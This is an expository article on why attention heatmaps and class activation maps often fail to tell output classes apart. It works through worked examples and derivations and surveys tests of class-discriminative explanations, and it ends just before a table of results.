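# Making attention-based explanations specific to each output class

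## Attention weights, class scores and what an explanation should do

A neural classifier learns from labelled examples to sort inputs into classes. For example, it may sort photographs by the object they show, film reviews by whether the reviewer liked the film, or tissue slides by tumour type. It computes a class score, or logit, for each class and returns the class with the highest score. These scores can depend on millions of learned parameters, so developers often accompany the answer with a heatmap, a copy of the text or image coloured to mark the parts that supposedly mattered. Many of these heatmaps display attention weights, the numbers that the classifier uses to average its internal vectors.

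Such a heatmap often stays the same whichever class the user asks about. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, shows a photograph of a husky with essentially identical heatmaps for the classes "Siberian husky" and "transverse flute". The problem also occurs between more plausible classes. Williamson, Ji and Dwyer (2025), in *CASE*, applied a popular heatmap method to one image for the network's first and second choices, and it highlighted nearly the same regions for both. Someone who saw only the first heatmap would probably find it reassuring. Rudin therefore objects to publishing heatmaps for the correct class alone, because readers would not notice if the maps were identical for every class and the model were always wrong.

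### From positions to one score per class

The simplest classifier with attention is the one that Bastings and Filippova (2020), in *The elephant in the interpretability room*, describe as typical of the debate over attention as explanation. Its input has $n$ positions, which are words in a text or patches in an image. The early part of the network turns each position $i$ into a vector $h_i$, a list of numbers that encodes the position and, in text models, some of its surroundings. A small scorer then gives each vector a number $e_i$, and a function called softmax turns those numbers into weights:

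$$e_i = v^\top \tanh(W_h h_i + W_q q), \qquad \alpha_i = \frac{\exp(e_i)}{\sum_j \exp(e_j)}$$

The network learns $v$, $W_h$ and $W_q$ in training. The vector $q$ is the query, which Brauwers and Frasincar (2022), in *A General Survey on Attention Mechanisms in Deep Learning*, compare to a question asked of the positions. In image captioning, for example, the query depends on how much of the caption has been generated. A classifier that reads a single text has no outside question, so $q$ is either another learned vector, fixed for all inputs, or left out. The $\alpha_i$ are the attention weights. The exponentials make each weight positive, and the division makes the weights sum to one.

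The classifier uses them to average the vectors into a single vector $z$, and then computes a score $y_c$ for each class $c$ from $z$:

$$z = \sum_i \alpha_i h_i, \qquad y_c = w_c^\top z + b_c$$

Each class has its own learned vector $w_c$ and number $b_c$. A second softmax, this time over the classes, turns the scores into probabilities.

Suppose a reviewer calls a film "charming but slow", and the vectors have two components: (2, 0) for "charming", (1, 1) for "but" and (0, 1) for "slow". With attention weights of 0.6, 0.1 and 0.3, the average $z$ is (1.3, 0.4). If the vector for the class "positive" is (1, −1) and the one for "negative" is (−1, 2), and both $b_c$ are zero, the scores are 0.9 and −0.5, which give probabilities of about 80 and 20 percent. A heatmap of this prediction shows 0.6, 0.1 and 0.3 whether a user asks about "positive" or "negative", because the class vectors are used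 only after the averaging.

Pathology models do the same thing on a larger scale. In *GCE-MIL* (2026), the input is a scan of a whole tissue slide, cut into hundreds to tens of thousands of patches, each represented by a vector of 1,024 numbers. Developers present the patches with the largest attention weights as the reason for the prediction. *GCE-MIL* objects that training rewarded those weights for accurate predictions, never for being good evidence.

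### The [CLS] token and attention heads

A transformer, the architecture that Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*, introduced for translation, has no single averaging step. It averages at every position, in every layer. The network multiplies each position's vector by three learned matrices to get a query, a key and a value. It compares the query of one position with the keys of all positions, and the resulting weights average the values:

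$$\text{Attention}(Q,K,V) = \text{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^\top}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right)V$$

Here $Q$, $K$ and $V$ hold the queries, keys and values for all positions, and $d_k$ is the length of a key. Dividing by $\sqrt{d_k}$ keeps the numbers in a range where training works. Each layer runs this calculation several times in parallel with different matrices, and each run is an attention head. The original transformer had eight heads per layer, joined their outputs end to end, and mixed them with one more matrix.

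We still have to choose which vector the classifier reads. *BERT* (Devlin, Chang and colleagues, 2018), a language model that many text classifiers build on, puts an extra symbol, the [CLS] token, in front of every input. The token corresponds to no word, but its vector picks up information from the real words as it passes through the layers. The final vector plays the role of $z$ in the simpler classifier, and a learned vector for each class turns it into that class's score. *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020) applies this design to images. Its Vision Transformer cuts an image into square patches, treats each patch like a word, and adds a learnable class token at the front. With patches 16 pixels wide, an image 160 pixels square becomes 100 positions plus the class token.

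Making a heatmap from such a model requires choosing among many weights. The smaller BERT model has 12 layers of 12 heads, so the [CLS] token alone has 144 sets of weights. The usual choice, described by Brocki, Binda and Chung (2023) in *Class-Discriminative Attention Maps for Vision Transformers*, is to take the weights that the [CLS] token's query gives to the patches in the last layer and average them over the heads. Attention rollout instead multiplies the weights of successive layers together to estimate how much each patch contributes to the final [CLS] token. This estimate is the same whichever class has the highest score (*Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection*, 2026).

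The last-layer picture can also mislead because each position's vector has by then absorbed information from other positions, as Bastings and Filippova note. A patch may therefore be bright because of something elsewhere in the image.

### Class activation maps, the other thing called attention

Image researchers also use the word "attention" for heatmaps that involve no attention weights. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016) do so in passing in *Grad-CAM*, when they describe a test of how well heatmaps locate objects. The kind of heatmap they introduced is properly called a class activation map. It comes from convolutional networks, an older architecture that slides small filters across an image. The last convolutional layer outputs a stack of feature maps $A^k$, also called channels. Each is a coarse grid, 14 by 14 in some common networks, and the number in each cell measures how strongly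 some learned pattern appears there.

The original method, in *Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization* (2015), needs a network that averages each feature map over its $Z$ places and feeds the averages straight into the class scores. Swapping the order of the two sums then gives the map for free:

$$y_c = \sum_k w_{k,c}\,\frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j} A^k_{ij} = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j}\;\sum_k w_{k,c}\,A^k_{ij}$$

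The inner sum on the right is the class activation map for class $c$. Summing this map over all positions and dividing by $Z$ gives the class score exactly.

Most networks have more layers between the feature maps and the scores, and for them there is no $w_{k,c}$ to read off. Grad-CAM replaces it with a gradient. The method starts from the score $y_c$ of the chosen class, before the softmax, and computes how much that score would change if each number in each feature map rose slightly. It averages these gradients over the places in each channel, which leaves one number per channel and class:

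$$g_{k,c} = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j} \frac{\partial y_c}{\partial A^k_{ij}}$$

Then it adds up the feature maps with these numbers as weights and sets every negative result to zero:

$$L_c = \max\!\left(0,\; \sum_k g_{k,c}\,A^k\right)$$

Selvaraju and colleagues drop the negative values because places that lower the score probably belong to other classes, and without this step the maps sometimes covered other objects too. Grad-CAM then enlarges the coarse grid to the size of the image. On the kind of network the 2015 method was designed for, Grad-CAM gives the same channel weights as that method.

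The Grad-CAM numbers $g_{k,c}$ are easy to confuse with attention weights, and many papers write both as $\alpha$. The Grad-CAM numbers belong to channels, can be negative, have no fixed sum and are computed separately for each class, whereas attention weights belong to positions, are never negative and sum to one. Eshghi, Saadatfar and colleagues (2026), in *Class Activation Mapping in Explainable Computer Vision*, reviewed 57 papers on class activation maps and found that most methods keep the weighted sum and differ in how they get the weights, where in the network they take the feature maps, and how they test the result. Score-CAM, for instance, uses no gradients. It masks the image with each feature map in turn and uses the class score of the masked image as that map's weight.

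### Class-specific maps that do not tell classes apart

An explanation is class-agnostic if the method computes it without reference to any class. The weights $\alpha_i$ of the simple classifier, the last-layer attention map from the [CLS] token and attention rollout are all class-agnostic. An explanation is class-specific if the method computes it for a named class, as Grad-CAM does. It is class-discriminative if it also actually differs between classes and shows what separates them.

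A map computed from one class's score can fail to be class-discriminative, meaning that it doesn't distinguish that class from others. Selvaraju and colleagues show this with a photograph of a cat and a dog. Guided backpropagation, which traces a class score back to individual pixels, produces nearly the same map for "cat" as for "dog". Grad-CAM highlights the cat for "cat" and the dog for "dog".

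Grad-CAM can fail in the same way, though. For example, a picture of a sled dog in snow might produce one feature map that responds to the muzzle, with the value 4 at the muzzle, 1 at the ears and 0 on the snow, and another that responds to the ears, with the values 0, 3 and 0. If the channel weights for "husky" are 3 and 1, the heatmap for "husky" has the values 12, 6 and 0. If the weights for "malamute" are 1.5 and 0.5, that heatmap has the values 6, 3 and 0. Papers often scale each heatmap separately before printing it, as Brocki and colleagues do, and after scaling these two are identical. Although Grad-CAM calculated a separate heatmap for each breed, the user learns nothing about why the network preferred one.

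The gradient of $y_c$ picks out whatever raises the score of class $c$, including features that raise another class's score just as much. In Williamson and colleagues' example of a tiger shark and a great white shark, general marine features support both classes and only a few details separate them. The literature uses "class-specific" and "class-discriminative" loosely. *Transformer Interpretability Beyond Attention Visualization* (2020) calls methods that return the same picture for every class "not class-specific in practice", which in the vocabulary above means class-specific but not class-discriminative.

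Similar maps for two classes are not always a mistake, either. If a network uses the dog's muzzle to score both breeds, an accurate map for each will highlight the muzzle. The network uses the muzzle differently for each breed, but a heatmap of locations cannot show how.

### Faithful, convincing, or useful for prediction

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, distinguish two properties that researchers had often conflated. Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation reflects what the model's output depended on, and plausibility is how convincing the explanation looks to people. If a network detects pneumonia from the lettering a particular hospital prints on its X-rays, a heatmap over the lettering is faithful, though a radiologist would find it absurd, while a heatmap over the cloudy part of the lung is plausible but unfaithful. Jacovi and Goldberg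 think a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case when a judge relies on a prediction of whether a defendant will reoffend, because the judge takes the explanation for the actual basis for the prediction.

They also argue that people cannot judge faithfulness by inspection, since anyone who already knew how the model worked would not need the explanation. They want faithfulness treated as a matter of degree, because any explanation simpler than the model leaves something out and no method could meet a standard of perfect faithfulness. Rudin starts from nearly the same observation, that a perfectly faithful explanation would be the model itself, but draws the harsher conclusion that high-stakes decisions should use models people can read directly.

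Simulatability is how well someone who has the explanation can predict the model's output. Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, measured it in two ways. In forward simulation, people predict the model's output on a new input. In counterfactual simulation, they see an input, the model's output and an explanation, and predict what the model will do with an altered version of that input. In the forward test, participants studied 16 examples with the model's predictions, predicted its output on new inputs, went back to the same 16 examples with explanations added, and then predicted again. The explanations were judged only by the change in accuracy between the two rounds. Such tests are difficult partly because an explanation can give the answer away and people can score well by guessing the true label. Language models can also act as the predictor, but *Limitations of Automated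 Simulatability* (2026) warns that they can get the answer without using the explanation.

*Evaluation of Saliency-based Explainability Method* (2021) uses a test of heatmaps that depends directly on the class. Participants see the maps for a network's top four classes and pick the one that belongs to the true class. If all four maps look alike, they can only guess.

An explanation can help people predict a model's outputs and still be unfaithful. Rudin describes a model that predicts rearrest from age and criminal history and does not explicitly use race. Because race is correlated with both in the data, someone using a rule based on race could predict many of the model's outputs but would be wrong about what the model uses.

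### Who needs an explanation for each class

Bastings and Filippova complain that papers on attention rarely state who an explanation is for and what that person wants to find out. Both affect what the map for each class should contain.

A developer checking an error wants to know why the network chose the wrong class over the right one. If the network labels a great white as a tiger shark, the great white is the contrast class, the alternative against which the prediction is explained. A map of everything shark-like in the photograph doesn't help, because it doesn't separate the two species. This developer needs faithfulness above all, and a map that looks odd to a person may be the most informative one, since the network may rely on odd features.

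If a model favours one tumour subtype over another, a pathologist wants to see which patches support each subtype. Ordinary attention weights cannot show this, because a large weight may mark strong evidence either for or against the prediction (*Finding Regions of Interest in Whole Slide Images Using Multiple Instance Learning*, 2024).

Someone who assigns several labels to one document needs a separate explanation for each label, including any evidence the labels share. A hospital coder may attach one billing code for diabetes and another for kidney disease to the same discharge summary, and has to be able to point to a passage that supports each. A single heatmap over both passages doesn't show which passage supports which code. But both codes can be correct, and a sentence about diabetic kidney damage may justify both. A method that removes whatever two classes have in common, as the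 developer with the sharks wants, could remove a sentence the coder needs.

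## Why one set of attention weights serves every class

In the simple classifier described above, the network computes its attention weights before it uses any class vector. Writing the average $z$ out inside the class score shows what follows from that order:

$$y_c = w_c^\top \sum_i \alpha_i h_i + b_c = \sum_i \alpha_i\,(w_c^\top h_i) + b_c$$

Each position $i$ adds the product of its attention weight and $w_c^\top h_i$ to the score for class $c$. In *CAR-MIL*, a paper on pathology classifiers, Chraki, Marza and colleagues (2026) interpret $w_c^\top h_i$ as the score that class $c$ would get if the input consisted of position $i$ alone. Only this factor depends on the class. An attention heatmap shows the attention weights, so it is the same for every class.

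This derivation assumes only that the last layer is linear. The attention weights change from one input to the next, but for each input, every class shares the same weights. With $n$ positions and $C$ classes, the network adds up $n \times C$ products, one for each position and class, while an attention heatmap shows only $n$ numbers.

### A headline with evidence for two classes

Suppose a classifier sorts headlines into politics and sport, and its input is "minister praises striker". The table gives made-up but typical values, with both $b_c$ set to zero.

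| Word | Attention weight | $w \cdot h$, politics | $w \cdot h$, sport | Product, politics | Product, sport | Sport minus politics |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| minister | 0.4 | 3 | −1 | 1.2 | −0.4 | −1.6 |
| praises | 0.2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| striker | 0.4 | −1 | 4 | −0.4 | 1.6 | 2.0 |
| Sum | 1.0 | | | 0.8 | 1.2 | 0.4 |

The classifier chooses sport, with a probability of about 60 percent. The attention heatmap shows "minister" and "striker" as equally important, whether the user asks about politics or sport. In the products, all the positive evidence for politics comes from "minister", and all of it for sport comes from "striker". The last column shows why the classifier chose sport over politics. "Striker" moved the decision 2.0 toward sport, and "minister" moved it 1.6 toward politics.

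The tie between the two words results from training. On a headline about politics, training raises the weight of words like "minister" because they help predict the correct class. On a headline about sport, it does the same for "striker". When a headline contains both, the scorer does not receive the label, so it gives weight to both. A large weight therefore shows that a word was useful for some class, but not which one.

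Multiplying by the class vector takes little computation, and some models include it in their design. *Inherently Interpretable Time Series Classification via Multiple Instance Learning* (2023) notes that plain attention measures only general importance across all classes. Its alternative designs multiply each time point's attention weight by that time point's class predictions.

The products show what each word contributed at the current weights, which is different from what would happen if the weights shifted. Chraki and colleagues derive the second quantity. If $e_i$ is the raw number that softmax turns into $\alpha_i$, then

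$$\frac{\partial y_c}{\partial e_i} = \alpha_i\Big(w_c^\top h_i - \sum_j \alpha_j\, w_c^\top h_j\Big)$$

The product for "praises" is zero for both classes, but raising the word's $e_i$ would shrink sport's lead slightly, at a rate of 0.08, because the extra attention weight has to come from the other two words.

### Evidence against a class

"Minister" has a weight of 0.4 and lowers the score for sport by 0.4. Softmax makes every weight positive, so an attention heatmap can show how important a word is but not that it counts against a class. The sign of $w_c^\top h_i$ determines whether the word raises or lowers the class score, and the heatmap omits it. *Model Agnostic Interpretability for Multiple Instance Learning* (2022) gives an example where the input is a collection of handwritten digits and the class depends on which digits it contains. Attention weights identify the 9s as important,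 but only the paper's own method, MILLI, also shows that they support class two and count against class zero.

Low attention weights did poorly at identifying opposing evidence when Chraki and colleagues tested them on a similar task with four classes. A collection is in class 0 if it contains neither an 8 nor a 9, class 1 if it contains only an 8 of the two, class 2 if it contains only a 9, and class 3 if it contains both. An 8 therefore supports classes 1 and 3 and counts against classes 0 and 2. The researchers ranked the digits by attention weight to find the supporting ones and by reversed attention weight to find the opposing ones, then scored both rankings on a scale where 100 is perfect. A standard attention classifier scored 86.8 for supporting digits, but its average over both rankings was 53.1, which implies about 19 for opposing digits.

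The identity explains why. A digit that counts strongly against a class is informative, so it gets a large weight, and reversing the ranking puts it last. Another classifier in the same test computes a score for each digit and class. Ordering digits by those scores gave an average of 76.8 over the two rankings, compared with 53.4 for the same model's attention weights, although the 76.8 varied a lot between training runs.

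### Vectors that have absorbed their neighbours

The identity splits the score among the vectors $h_i$, but a person looking at a heatmap sees words. *On Identifiability in Transformers* (Brunner, Liu and colleagues, 2019) used gradients to estimate what share of each position's vector in BERT came from each input word, across 408 sentences. After the first of the 12 layers, the median share from a position's own word was 30.6 percent. After the last layer it was 10.7 percent, and at about 30 percent of positions some other word contributed more than the position's own. A simple linear mapping could still recover the right word for 93 percent of positions in the last layer, so a vector can identify its word even when most of its content comes from elsewhere.

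In some classifiers the mixing goes so far that the choice of weights hardly matters. Tutek and Šnajder (2020), in *Staying True to Your Word*, studied recurrent networks that read a text word by word in both directions before attention averages the resulting vectors. They derived the same sum of products, then passed each word's vector through the final layer on its own to get the prediction the model would make if that word had all the attention.

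In the ordinary model, most words, including neutral ones, gave nearly the same probability as the full text. Tutek and Šnajder call this lateral information leakage and trace it to the training objective, which rewards predicting the right label but doesn't reward keeping each word's vector close to the word.

Because of leakage, multiplying by the class vector may also fail to make the maps class-specific. If every $h_i$ is close to one common vector, then $w_c^\top h_i$ is close to the same number $s_c$ at every position, and the products are close to $\alpha_i s_c$. After scaling for display, the map for every class with a positive $s_c$ looks nearly the same as the attention heatmap.

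Tutek and Šnajder reduced the leakage by adding a penalty on the distance between each hidden vector and the input vector of its word. On the task of telling world news from business news, the average probability that single words gave fell from 0.887 to 0.615. The model also depended more on its attention weights. Shuffling them lowered F1 (an accuracy measure that combines precision and recall) by 3.9 points in the ordinary model and 14.6 points in the penalised one. The penalty itself lowered F1 from 95.9 to 95.0.

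They see this fragility as an improvement, because fewer alternative sets of weights now lead to the same answer. In a preliminary test with three recurrent layers instead of one, shuffling lowered the ordinary model's score on the same task by only 0.1 points, so leakage probably gets worse with more layers.

### Different weights, same scores

Even without leakage, more than one set of weights may produce the same prediction. Suppose the headline is "minister praises striker today", and the vector for "today" is halfway between those for "minister" and "striker". Weights of 0.3, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.2 give the scores 0.8 and 1.2, as before. Weights of 0.1, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.6 give the same scores, because taking 0.2 from each of the two nouns and giving 0.4 to "today" does not change the average vector. In the second heatmap, however, "today" appears to be the main reason for the prediction.

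Brunner and colleagues proved that different attention weights commonly give the same output in transformers. An attention head outputs a weighted sum of vectors, one for each position in the text, and in BERT each vector has 64 components. When a text has more than 65 positions, there is always a way to change the weights without changing the output or their total of one. Softmax weights are all above zero, so they stay positive if the change is small enough. Infinitely many sets of weights therefore give the same head output and the same score for every class. Brunner and colleagues suggest subtracting the part of the weights that cannot affect the output. In BERT's middle layers, this removes a large peak of attention on the symbol that separates sentences.

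Bhardwaj, Majumder and colleagues (2021), in *More Identifiable yet Equally Performant Transformers for Text Classification*, found a gap in the argument. A head cannot produce arbitrary weights, because it computes them from queries and keys, and short keys limit which tables of weights are possible. They built 1,000 alternative tables for each of a set of film reviews with 66 to 128 tokens, and the head could not have produced any of them. They conclude that the weights are closer to unique than Brunner and colleagues thought, though still not guaranteed to be. But the limit applies to the whole table, which has one row per position, and does not rule out any single row. A classifier that reads only the [CLS] token depends on one row of the last layer, so the correction probably helps little with the heatmaps people are usually shown.

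Naim and Asher (2024), in *On explaining with attention matrices*, defend attention as an explanation. They also clean the weights by removing the part that has no effect, but they keep the sum at one. Earlier researchers had built alternative weights that gave the same predictions as the original weights. These alternatives had the same cleaned version as the originals, and swapping in a different cleaned version changed the predictions.

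They also argue that the cleaned weights are never negative, which would make them easy to read as shares. But these weights can be negative. For example, if three positions have the output values 1, 0 and −1 and the weights 0.98, 0.01 and 0.01, the cleaned weight of the third position is about −0.15. Even unique weights would have no class index $c$, so the heatmap would still be the same for every class.

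### Which heads matter for which class

A transformer has many attention heads, and here some information about the class survives outside the products. In a network with one attention layer, $M$ heads and a linear output, the score is

$$y_c = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\sum_i \alpha_i^{(m)}\,\big(w_c^{(m)\top} v_i^{(m)}\big)$$

where $v_i^{(m)}$ is the value vector of position $i$ in head $m$, and $w_c^{(m)}$ is the part of the class vector that applies to that head. No head's weights depend on the class, but a head can matter a great deal for one class and hardly at all for another.

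Suppose one head gives the three words of the headline weights of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, and a second head gives them 0.1, 0.2 and 0.7. The usual heatmap averages the heads and shows 0.4, 0.2 and 0.4, the same tie as before. If the politics score depends mostly on the first head, a map that counts the first head at 90 percent and the second at 10 percent shows 0.64, 0.2 and 0.16, with "minister" highest.

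*Attention-guided classification and tumor localization of combined hepatocellular-cholangiocarcinoma* (2026) applies this idea to slides of liver tumours. It scores each attention head with the classifier weights for a given class, turns the scores into positive shares with a softmax, and mixes the heads' maps by these shares. Because the shares are positive, the resulting map cannot show evidence against a class. It also cannot separate two classes if all the heads give weight to the same patches.

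*Head Pursuit* (2025) offers some evidence that heads specialise. In LLaVA, a language model that also takes images as input, intervening on a small selected set of heads significantly disrupted image classification. Datasets with related meanings tended to share more of the selected heads. Because this comparison is between whole datasets, it is stronger evidence that heads specialise by subject than that each class has its own heads.

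### What gradient and perturbation methods include

*Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability* (Lopardo, Precioso and Garreau, 2024) compares attention with two other kinds of explanation by deriving exact or approximate formulas for a network of this one-layer form. The network has a [CLS] query, several heads and a linear output, but lacks the skip connections and extra nonlinear steps of a full transformer. The paper covers two-class sentiment analysis, but its results carry over to any chosen class in a larger set.

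Their first theorem gives the gradient of the score with respect to the input vector $x_i$ of a word:

$$\nabla_{x_i} y_c = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m}\alpha_i\left[W_v^\top w_c + \frac{1}{\sqrt{d}}\; w_c^\top\Big(v_i - \sum_j \alpha_j v_j\Big)\,W_k^\top q\right]$$

Everything inside the sum belongs to head $m$. $W_v$ and $W_k$ are the matrices that produce the values and keys, $q$ is the [CLS] query and $d$ is the length of a key. The first term in the bracket is the effect of changing the word's value vector while the attention weights stay fixed. The second is the effect of changing the word's attention weight, which matters most when its value vector is unlike the average. The attention weight multiplies both terms, so gradients and attention tend to correlate in this network. But both terms also depend on the class vector $w_c$, which is not used to compute the attention weights.

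The second theorem concerns LIME, a perturbation method. LIME makes many copies of a text with random words replaced by a placeholder, records the model's outputs, and fits a linear model that gives each word a coefficient. In the limit, the coefficient of word $i$ is approximately

$$\beta_i \approx \frac{3}{2M}\sum_m w_c^{(m)\top}\left(\alpha_i^{(m)}v_i^{(m)} - \tilde\alpha_i^{(m)}\tilde v_i^{(m)}\right)$$

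where the tilde marks the values for a text made up entirely of placeholders. If the placeholders contribute nothing, the coefficient is one and a half times the average over heads of the product $\alpha_i(w_c^\top v_i)$ from the identity.

The proof assumes that the text is long, that no word occurs twice, and that the value vectors and raw attention numbers stay within fixed bounds. It also assumes that LIME uses many perturbed copies of the text and settings close to its defaults. In experiments, the formula matched LIME well for texts of a few dozen words, even when some words repeated.

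In both formulas, a word with $w_c^\top v_i = 0$ contributes nothing directly to the score, however large its attention weight. In one sentiment example, attention ranked "popular" as the most important word, whether averaged over the heads or taken at its maximum, and no other method did. All the methods ranked "questionable" highly, but only LIME and one gradient method marked it as negative. The other gradient methods in the comparison did not, so a method can use the class score and still fail to show whether a word counts for or against the class.

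Lopardo, Precioso and Garreau conclude that post-hoc explanation methods can give more useful insights than attention weights alone. They prove what attention leaves out in the network they study, but warn that the proof may not transfer directly to deep transformers, where approximation errors can build up from layer to layer.

### Why class activation maps can coincide

Class activation maps do depend on the class, since Grad-CAM and its relatives weight the channels by their effect on one class's score. *Certified Interpretability Robustness for Class Activation Mapping* (2023) gives the usual view that a major advantage of these maps is locating the regions that separate similar classes. But the feature maps $A^k$, like attention weights, have no class index. Classes differ only in the numbers $w_{k,c}$ that multiply the channels, as the formula in *Weakly-supervised fire segmentation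 by visualizing intermediate CNN layers* (2021) shows.

In the dog example above, the two breeds had proportional channel weights, so their scaled maps were identical. Maps can also look alike when the channel weights are quite different. Suppose a photograph contains a single animal, and every active channel is brightest on it. One channel has the values 4 on the head, 2 on the body and 0 on the background, and another has 3, 2 and 0. A class with channel weights 3 and 1 gets a map of 15, 8 and 0, and a class with weights 1 and 3 gets 13, 8 and 0. Scaled to the same maximum, both maps show a bright head, a dimmer body and a dark background, although the two classes rely on different channels.

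### When overlap is correct

Similar maps for different classes can also be accurate, as with the dog's muzzle above. This is easy to check in the digit task, where the rules determine which classes each digit supports. In a collection with an 8 and a 9, both digits support class 3. The 8 also supports class 1, but the 9 is evidence against it. Accurate maps of supporting evidence for classes 1 and 3 therefore overlap on the 8, and a training penalty that removed this overlap would make at least one of them wrong. Attention weights that highlight both digits are right about class 3 but misleading about class 1, and a user who sees only the heatmap cannot tell whether a highlighted digit supports a class or counts against it.

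Trained image networks also seem to share more evidence between similar classes than between dissimilar ones. *CHIP* (2019) estimated which channels matter for each class in VGG16, a convolutional network. Bullfrogs and tree frogs shared some important channels, while tree frogs and zebras rarely did. If the overlap came only from the explanation method, tree frogs and zebras should have overlapped about as much as the two kinds of frog.

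Identical heatmaps for two classes are therefore a defect only when the products behind them differ. "Minister" has the same attention weight for politics and sport, but its products are 1.2 and −0.4, so a heatmap that treats it alike for both classes is wrong about at least one of them. If the muzzle adds 5 to both the husky score and the malamute score, heatmaps that show it equally bright for both breeds are accurate. The muzzle cancels out in the difference between the two scores, and only features that contribute unequally, such as the ears, remain.

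Equal products are weaker evidence of shared support when the word vectors contain information from one another. The vector for "praises" may support sport only because it contains information from "striker", and a table of products would then show that support under the wrong word. To find out which words both scores depend on, one has to change the words themselves and measure both scores.

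## Tests of whether an explanation changes with the class

One check is to make a map for each of two classes on the same input and measure how much the maps overlap. This is faster than changing the input many times and measuring both class scores. Class-agnostic methods such as attention rollout always fail, because their two maps are the same. The check is informative for methods like Grad-CAM, which compute a map for a chosen class but may return nearly the same map for another.

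### Measuring the overlap

The simplest measure counts shared positions. It takes the $k$ brightest positions in each map, $T_1$ and $T_2$, and computes the share that appears in both:

$$F = \frac{|T_1 \cap T_2|}{k}$$

*The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (Krishna, Han and colleagues, 2022) defines feature agreement as the fraction of top-ranked features that two explanations share. A 224-by-224 image has 50,176 pixels, so the top 5 percent is about 2,500 pixels. If two maps share 1,500 of them, their feature agreement is 0.6. Two unrelated maps would have a feature agreement of about 0.05 by chance.

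Krishna and colleagues originally designed feature agreement to compare two explanation methods on one prediction. They interviewed 25 data scientists about what counts as a disagreement. Twenty-one relied mainly on the set of top features, and 19 also cared about a feature's sign, meaning whether it counted for or against the class. Feature agreement ignores sign. In the headline example, "minister" and "striker" have the two largest products for both politics and sport, but each word supports one class and counts against the other. Feature agreement on the top two words is therefore 1, while sign agreement, a stricter variant that counts only shared features with the same sign, is 0.

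*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) separates measures of agreement between explanations that use only the top $k$ features from those that use all of them. Spearman's rank correlation compares the order of all positions. It is 1 when the orders are the same, 0 when they are unrelated, and −1 when one is the reverse of the other. The two kinds of measure can give different results for the same pair of maps. If both maps are bright on a dog and dark on the lawn, but one peaks at the head and the other at the tail, the rank correlation is high while the top 5 percent of positions may not overlap at all.

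Image researchers also use the structural similarity index (SSIM), which compares two pictures patch by patch:

$$\text{SSIM} = \frac{a + 2s_{12}}{a + s_1^2 + s_2^2}\times\frac{b + 2m_1 m_2}{b + m_1^2 + m_2^2}$$

Here $m$ and $s^2$ are the mean and variance of each map in the patch, $s_{12}$ is the covariance of the two maps, and $a$ and $b$ are small constants. Identical maps score 1.

Every one of these measures rewards noise. *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (Binder, Weber and colleagues, 2022) proves this for SSIM. Among maps whose patches do not vary in opposite directions, a random map with zero covariance has the lowest expected score. The paper criticises a different test, which replaces a network's trained weights with random numbers and checks whether the map changes, but the proof concerns only the comparison of two maps, so it applies here too. A program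 that ignored the network and drew random dots for each class would look highly class-discriminative. *Don't Get Me Wrong* (2022), a study of heatmaps for time series, therefore treats a class-sensitivity score as meaningful only if the map is also faithful.

### Which two classes to compare

The easiest test compares the maps for the most and the least likely class. *There and Back Again* (Rebuffi, Fong and colleagues, 2020) computed the rank correlation between these two maps for 1,000 ImageNet photographs, one from each class. Guided backpropagation scored close to 1 at every layer tested, while Grad-CAM's score was negative. *Quantitative Evaluations on Saliency Methods* (Li, Bai and colleagues, 2020) repeated the comparison with Pearson correlation, which uses the maps' values instead of their ranks. Averaged over two datasets and two networks, guided backpropagation scored 0.99, the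 plain gradient 0.461 and Grad-CAM 0.013.

The two groups interpret negative scores differently. Rebuffi and colleagues want a score near zero, because the least likely class is usually absent from the image, so its map should be uninformative. Li and colleagues accept anything near or below zero. They also call the check necessary but not sufficient, since a poor method can also score low.

This check is easy for Grad-CAM to pass. In one of Rebuffi and colleagues' examples, the network classifies the photograph as a corgi and ranks the black widow spider as the least likely class, so few people would ask why it did not choose the spider.

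Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2019), in *When Explanations Lie*, compared explanations for the true class with explanations for a random class on 200 ImageNet images. They used SSIM, an image similarity measure that gives identical images a score of 1. Many methods that pass a relevance score backwards through the network under modified rules scored very close to 1, meaning their explanations barely changed with the class. The other methods scored between 0.4 and 0.8.

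Sixt and colleagues also found a mechanism for the failures. Several of the modified rules multiply the relevance score by one matrix per layer, and these matrices have no negative entries. As the layers accumulate, the product approaches a matrix that maps every starting vector to the same direction. The choice of class sets only the starting vector, so it affects only the overall scale of the map, which rescaling for display removes. They suspect that few people noticed because the usual benchmark images contain a single object, so the map for one class could not highlight an object of another.

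The hardest comparison is between the network's two most probable classes, which often share most of their evidence. Eriksson, Israelsson and Kallhauge (2025), in *Reproducibility review of "Why Not Other Classes?"*, compared these classes on photographs of birds, using only images for which the network gave the second class a probability above 10 percent. The ordinary maps for the two classes differed mostly in intensity. After the researchers subtracted the evidence for competing classes, the maps were almost complementary.

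A catalogue of tests from DFKI, a German AI research centre, lists comparisons of a class's explanation with that of the least likely class, a random class or, in a binary task, the other class. It does not choose among them. It bases the need for explanations to differ between classes on plausibility, since distinct maps make each class's rationale easier for people to follow, whereas Li and colleagues derive it from faithfulness. However, faithfulness alone does not require low overlap, because two classes may depend on the same evidence.

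### The CASE test

Williamson and colleagues compared explanations for the first and second choices of four convolutional networks: ResNet-50, VGG-19, DenseNet-201 and ConvNeXt-Large. For each network, they drew 1,000 validation images at random, kept those it classified correctly, and measured feature agreement on the top 5 percent of pixels. They then ran a Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which ranks the images by how far their agreement is from 50 percent and checks whether the ranks of the images below 50 percent add up to more than the ranks of those above it. A method passes if the median agreement is significantly below 50 percent, at p < 0.05.

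They tested five existing methods and their own, CASE. Besides Grad-CAM and Score-CAM, the existing methods were Grad-CAM++, which averages the gradients differently, LayerCAM, which weights each place by its own gradient, and Ablation-CAM, which switches off one feature map at a time and measures how far the class score falls. These are the results on ImageNet:

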